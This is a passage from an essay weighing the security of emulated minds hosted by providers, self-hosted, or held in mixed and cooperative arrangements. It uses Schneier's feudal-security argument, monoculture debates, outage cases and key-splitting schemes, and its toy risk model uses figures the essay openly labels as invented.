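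The security writer Bruce Schneier compares large technology companies to feudal lords and their users to vassals in *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism* (2012), and he developed the comparison the next year in *More on Feudal Security*. Users give up control of their data and devices, and in return the companies protect them. He thinks the companies are much better at security than the average user, and that small organisations are also safer with them than on their own. He is less sure about large companies with their own security departments.

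Vassals had little recourse when their lord mistreated them. Schneier observes that technology companies make it hard to leave, change their rules to suit themselves, often give data to governments without a warrant, and make mistakes that affect hundreds of thousands of people. A mind could suffer from all of these. A provider that wanted to keep a customer could make the mind hard to export, or could export it and secretly keep a copy.

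One reader of the essay recalled that Amazon had erased George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the seller did not own the copyright. The customers got their money back but lost the book. A provider might likewise delete a mind during a dispute over who owned it.

Another reader objected that these companies are not lords, because none has a monopoly and people can choose another service. Competition would give providers a reason to treat minds well, especially new customers who could still go elsewhere. But a mind that moved to another provider could not confirm that the old one had deleted its copy. The kind of encryption Christiano proposes would be a better safeguard than competition, because the provider could then switch the mind off but not read or alter it.

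Without such encryption, the danger from the provider is a clear reason to self-host. However, Schneier's lords also include companies that make phones and e-readers and still control them in people's homes. A mind that wanted to be independent would need a machine that its manufacturer could not change remotely without permission.

### A model with invented figures

A simple model shows how these risks combine. All its figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

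| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| s | Yearly chance that an intruder gets into a self-hosted mind | 2% |
| p | Yearly chance of a serious breach at the provider | 1% |
| f | Share of the provider's minds that such a breach reaches | 0.5 |
| i | Yearly chance that an insider at the provider attacks a given mind | 0.3% |
| a | Yearly chance that someone takes over the mind's own account | 0.4% |

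The yearly risk for a hosted mind is approximately

p × f + i + a = 1% × 0.5 + 0.3% + 0.4% = 1.2%

Among a million minds, self-hosting would produce 20,000 victims a year and hosting with a provider would produce 12,000 on average. But a typical year at the provider would have only about 7,000 victims, and roughly once a century thieves would take 500,000 minds in a single breach. Someone choosing only for themselves might not care about this, since their own risk at the provider is 1.2% a year whether minds are stolen separately or all at once. A government should care, because a thief could put half a million skilled minds to work together.

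Small changes to the figures can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Self-hosted, per year | Hosted, per year | Self-hosted, per century | Hosted, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2% | 1.2% | 87% | 70% |
| Careful owner (s = 0.5%) | 0.5% | 1.2% | 39% | 70% |
| Serious breach every 20 years on average (p = 5%) | 2% | 3.2% | 87% | 96% |
| Breach reaches only 5% of minds (f = 0.05) | 2% | 0.75% | 87% | 53% |

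A careful owner would do better at home even if the provider never had a serious breach, because the risks from insiders and account takeovers alone add up to 0.7%. If all the other figures keep their original values, an average owner would do better with the provider unless it has a serious breach more often than about once in 38 years. The third change shows how much a provider could gain by dividing its systems so that an intruder in one part could not reach the others.

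The results for a century matter more than the difference between the arrangements. Even the careful owner has a 39% chance of at least one intrusion in a century, assuming that the risk stays the same every year, which it probably would not. A risk of 1% a century would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%, which is 120 times lower than the hosted figure and 200 times lower than the self-hosted figure. A mind that expected to live for centuries could not be satisfied with either arrangement at anything like these rates.

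The 2% figure for self-hosting could be too high or too low. DeadBolt's largest wave alone may have hit 14% of the QNAP devices visible on the internet, while the rough estimates for people who held their own cryptocurrency keys in 2025 were all below 1%. The model also gives every intrusion the same weight, although a mind with a good backup could recover from deletion.

### When home machines fail together

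So far the model assumes that break-ins at home happen independently, which would be wrong if most self-hosted minds ran the same software. Suppose that half of the 2% risk comes from individual mistakes and half from shared flaws, which attackers discover about once in 50 years and use to break into half of all homes. The average is still 20,000 victims a year per million minds, but a typical year has 10,000 and a bad one has over 500,000. Breaches as large as the provider's worst would then happen twice as often among self-hosted minds as at the provider.

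Geer and colleagues wrote their report because nearly all home computers ran Microsoft Windows. They explained that a spare computer protects its owner if the first one breaks down by chance, but not against an attack that works on both. They recommended using several kinds of system, as farmers grow several crops so that one disease can't destroy the whole harvest. Geer later cited research by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once one system reached 43% of the machines in a network. If that result held for minds, three emulation programs with equal shares would be much safer than one dominant program.

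Schneier helped write the 2003 report but had partly changed his mind by 2010. His essay *Software Monoculture* points out that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different settings, firewalls and patches. He also argued that two varieties are little better than one, and that experts running a single system may keep it safer than less skilled people running two. DeadBolt's largest wave reached a much higher share of its possible victims than Storm did, perhaps because the owners of ready-made storage boxes rarely change them much.

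The Air Force workshop found that experts can prepare one secure configuration for a uniform system, which prevents configuration attacks, but a flaw in the shared software then exposes every machine. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to switch to software flaws once the configuration mistakes, which are easier to exploit, were gone. They also warned that an intruder who captured the program separating virtual machines could control every server it ran. A provider's machines would also be a uniform system, with the added danger of central control.

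In 2015 Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that it was still an open question whether uniform systems are more vulnerable. He said a well-funded one can be very hard to break into, but a single break-in compromises everything. The home cases suggest that uniformity would reduce the average risk for most households, because so many left factory passwords or unsafe settings in place, but it would probably also increase the damage in the worst year.

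Software makers can get some of the benefits of diversity without writing several programs by having each machine randomly arrange the same program differently in its memory. An attack that expects to find something in a particular place will then usually crash the program without taking control. Herley gives this as an example of turning a scalable attack into one that takes work on each victim. The workshop's report objected that the technique replaces break-ins with outages, which a military can't always tolerate. Most minds with a good backup would presumably accept an occasional crash to avoid theft.

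Diversity is less useful among the machines that hold a single mind. If a mind kept a readable backup on each of three different systems, an intruder would have to break into all three to delete it, but only into the weakest one to steal it. Geer (2024) makes a similar point about large systems in *It Is Time to Act*. Extra components make a random fault less likely to bring down the whole system, but they can make a deliberate attack more likely to do so.

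### Mixed arrangements

A mind could run on a home machine whose owner controlled the hardware while a company installed patches remotely. But the company could then cause thousands of these machines to fail at once. ProMarket describes how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows installations in July 2024, grounding planes and cutting hospitals off from medical records. Those computers belonged to CrowdStrike's customers or their suppliers, and owning them did not protect them from the update.

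In the model, suppose that professional maintenance reduces the home risk from 2% to 0.5%. If the company had as much access as a hosting provider, its breaches and insiders would add 0.8%, for a total of 1.3%, slightly worse than ordinary hosting. The arrangement is safer than hosting only if the company has much less access. It might offer signed updates but be unable to log in or copy the disk. It could also release each update to 5% of homes at first and let minds refuse it. If these limits reduced the risk from breaches to 0.05% and from insiders to 0.1%, the total would be 0.65%, about half the risk of ordinary hosting. This reduction depends on someone noticing a malicious update before the rest of the homes install it.

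A cooperative would be a provider owned by the minds it hosted. Members could dismiss the managers, read the access logs and decide when to hand over data, subject to the law. This addresses Schneier's complaint that users have no power over the companies they depend on. A cooperative would help less against outside attackers. One with 200 members could lose at most 200 minds in a breach, but each member's risk would depend on how often breaches happened. A small organisation also could not afford many security staff.

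If a serious breach happened every 25 years on average and reached every member, it would add 4 percentage points to each member's annual risk, twice the invented risk of self-hosting. Several cooperatives could share the cost of expert staff and still keep separate keys, though the shared staff would then be insiders at all of them. A cooperative would suit minds that feared their provider more than they feared strangers.

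A mind could also split its backups or keys between several hosts. For example, it could encrypt the backups and divide the key so that any two of three hosts can together restore the mind, as with bitcoin. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) studies such schemes by giving each key four possible states: safe, lost, leaked (the owner and an attacker both have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). A scheme fails if the owner loses access or an attacker gains it.

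With invented chances of 1% each for a key being lost, leaked or stolen, the results are as follows.

| Scheme | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One key | 3% |
| Two keys, both needed | 4% |
| Two keys, either one enough | 4% |
| Three keys, any two enough | 0.2% |

Adding a second host therefore makes things slightly worse, while a third makes them much better. Eyal finds that requiring any two of three keys is the best choice in many realistic settings, and that different kinds of key often work better than three of the same kind. A fourth key doesn't always help. His model treats a lost key and a stolen one as equally bad, but a mind might rather risk losing a backup than risk someone copying it. It could then require all three keys and keep a separate backup in a vault.

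These calculations assume that the hosts fail independently, which customers may find hard to check. Three backup companies could all rent their machines from Amazon. When Amazon's cloud failed for 15 hours on 20 October 2025, it disrupted at least hundreds of other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025). The outage did not require a break-in, but an intruder could exploit the same dependence. Schneier's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* warns that outsourcing can hide such connections and give companies a false sense of security. Before splitting a key, a mind should ask each host which other companies it relies on.

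Splitting also protects only what is in storage. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) points out that even a key kept in a vault has to be decrypted in an ordinary processor when its owner signs a payment, and an intruder on that computer could read it. A bitcoin owner's key is exposed only for a moment, but a mind would be readable on whichever machine it was using for as long as it was awake, unless someone makes it affordable to run a mind while it is encrypted.
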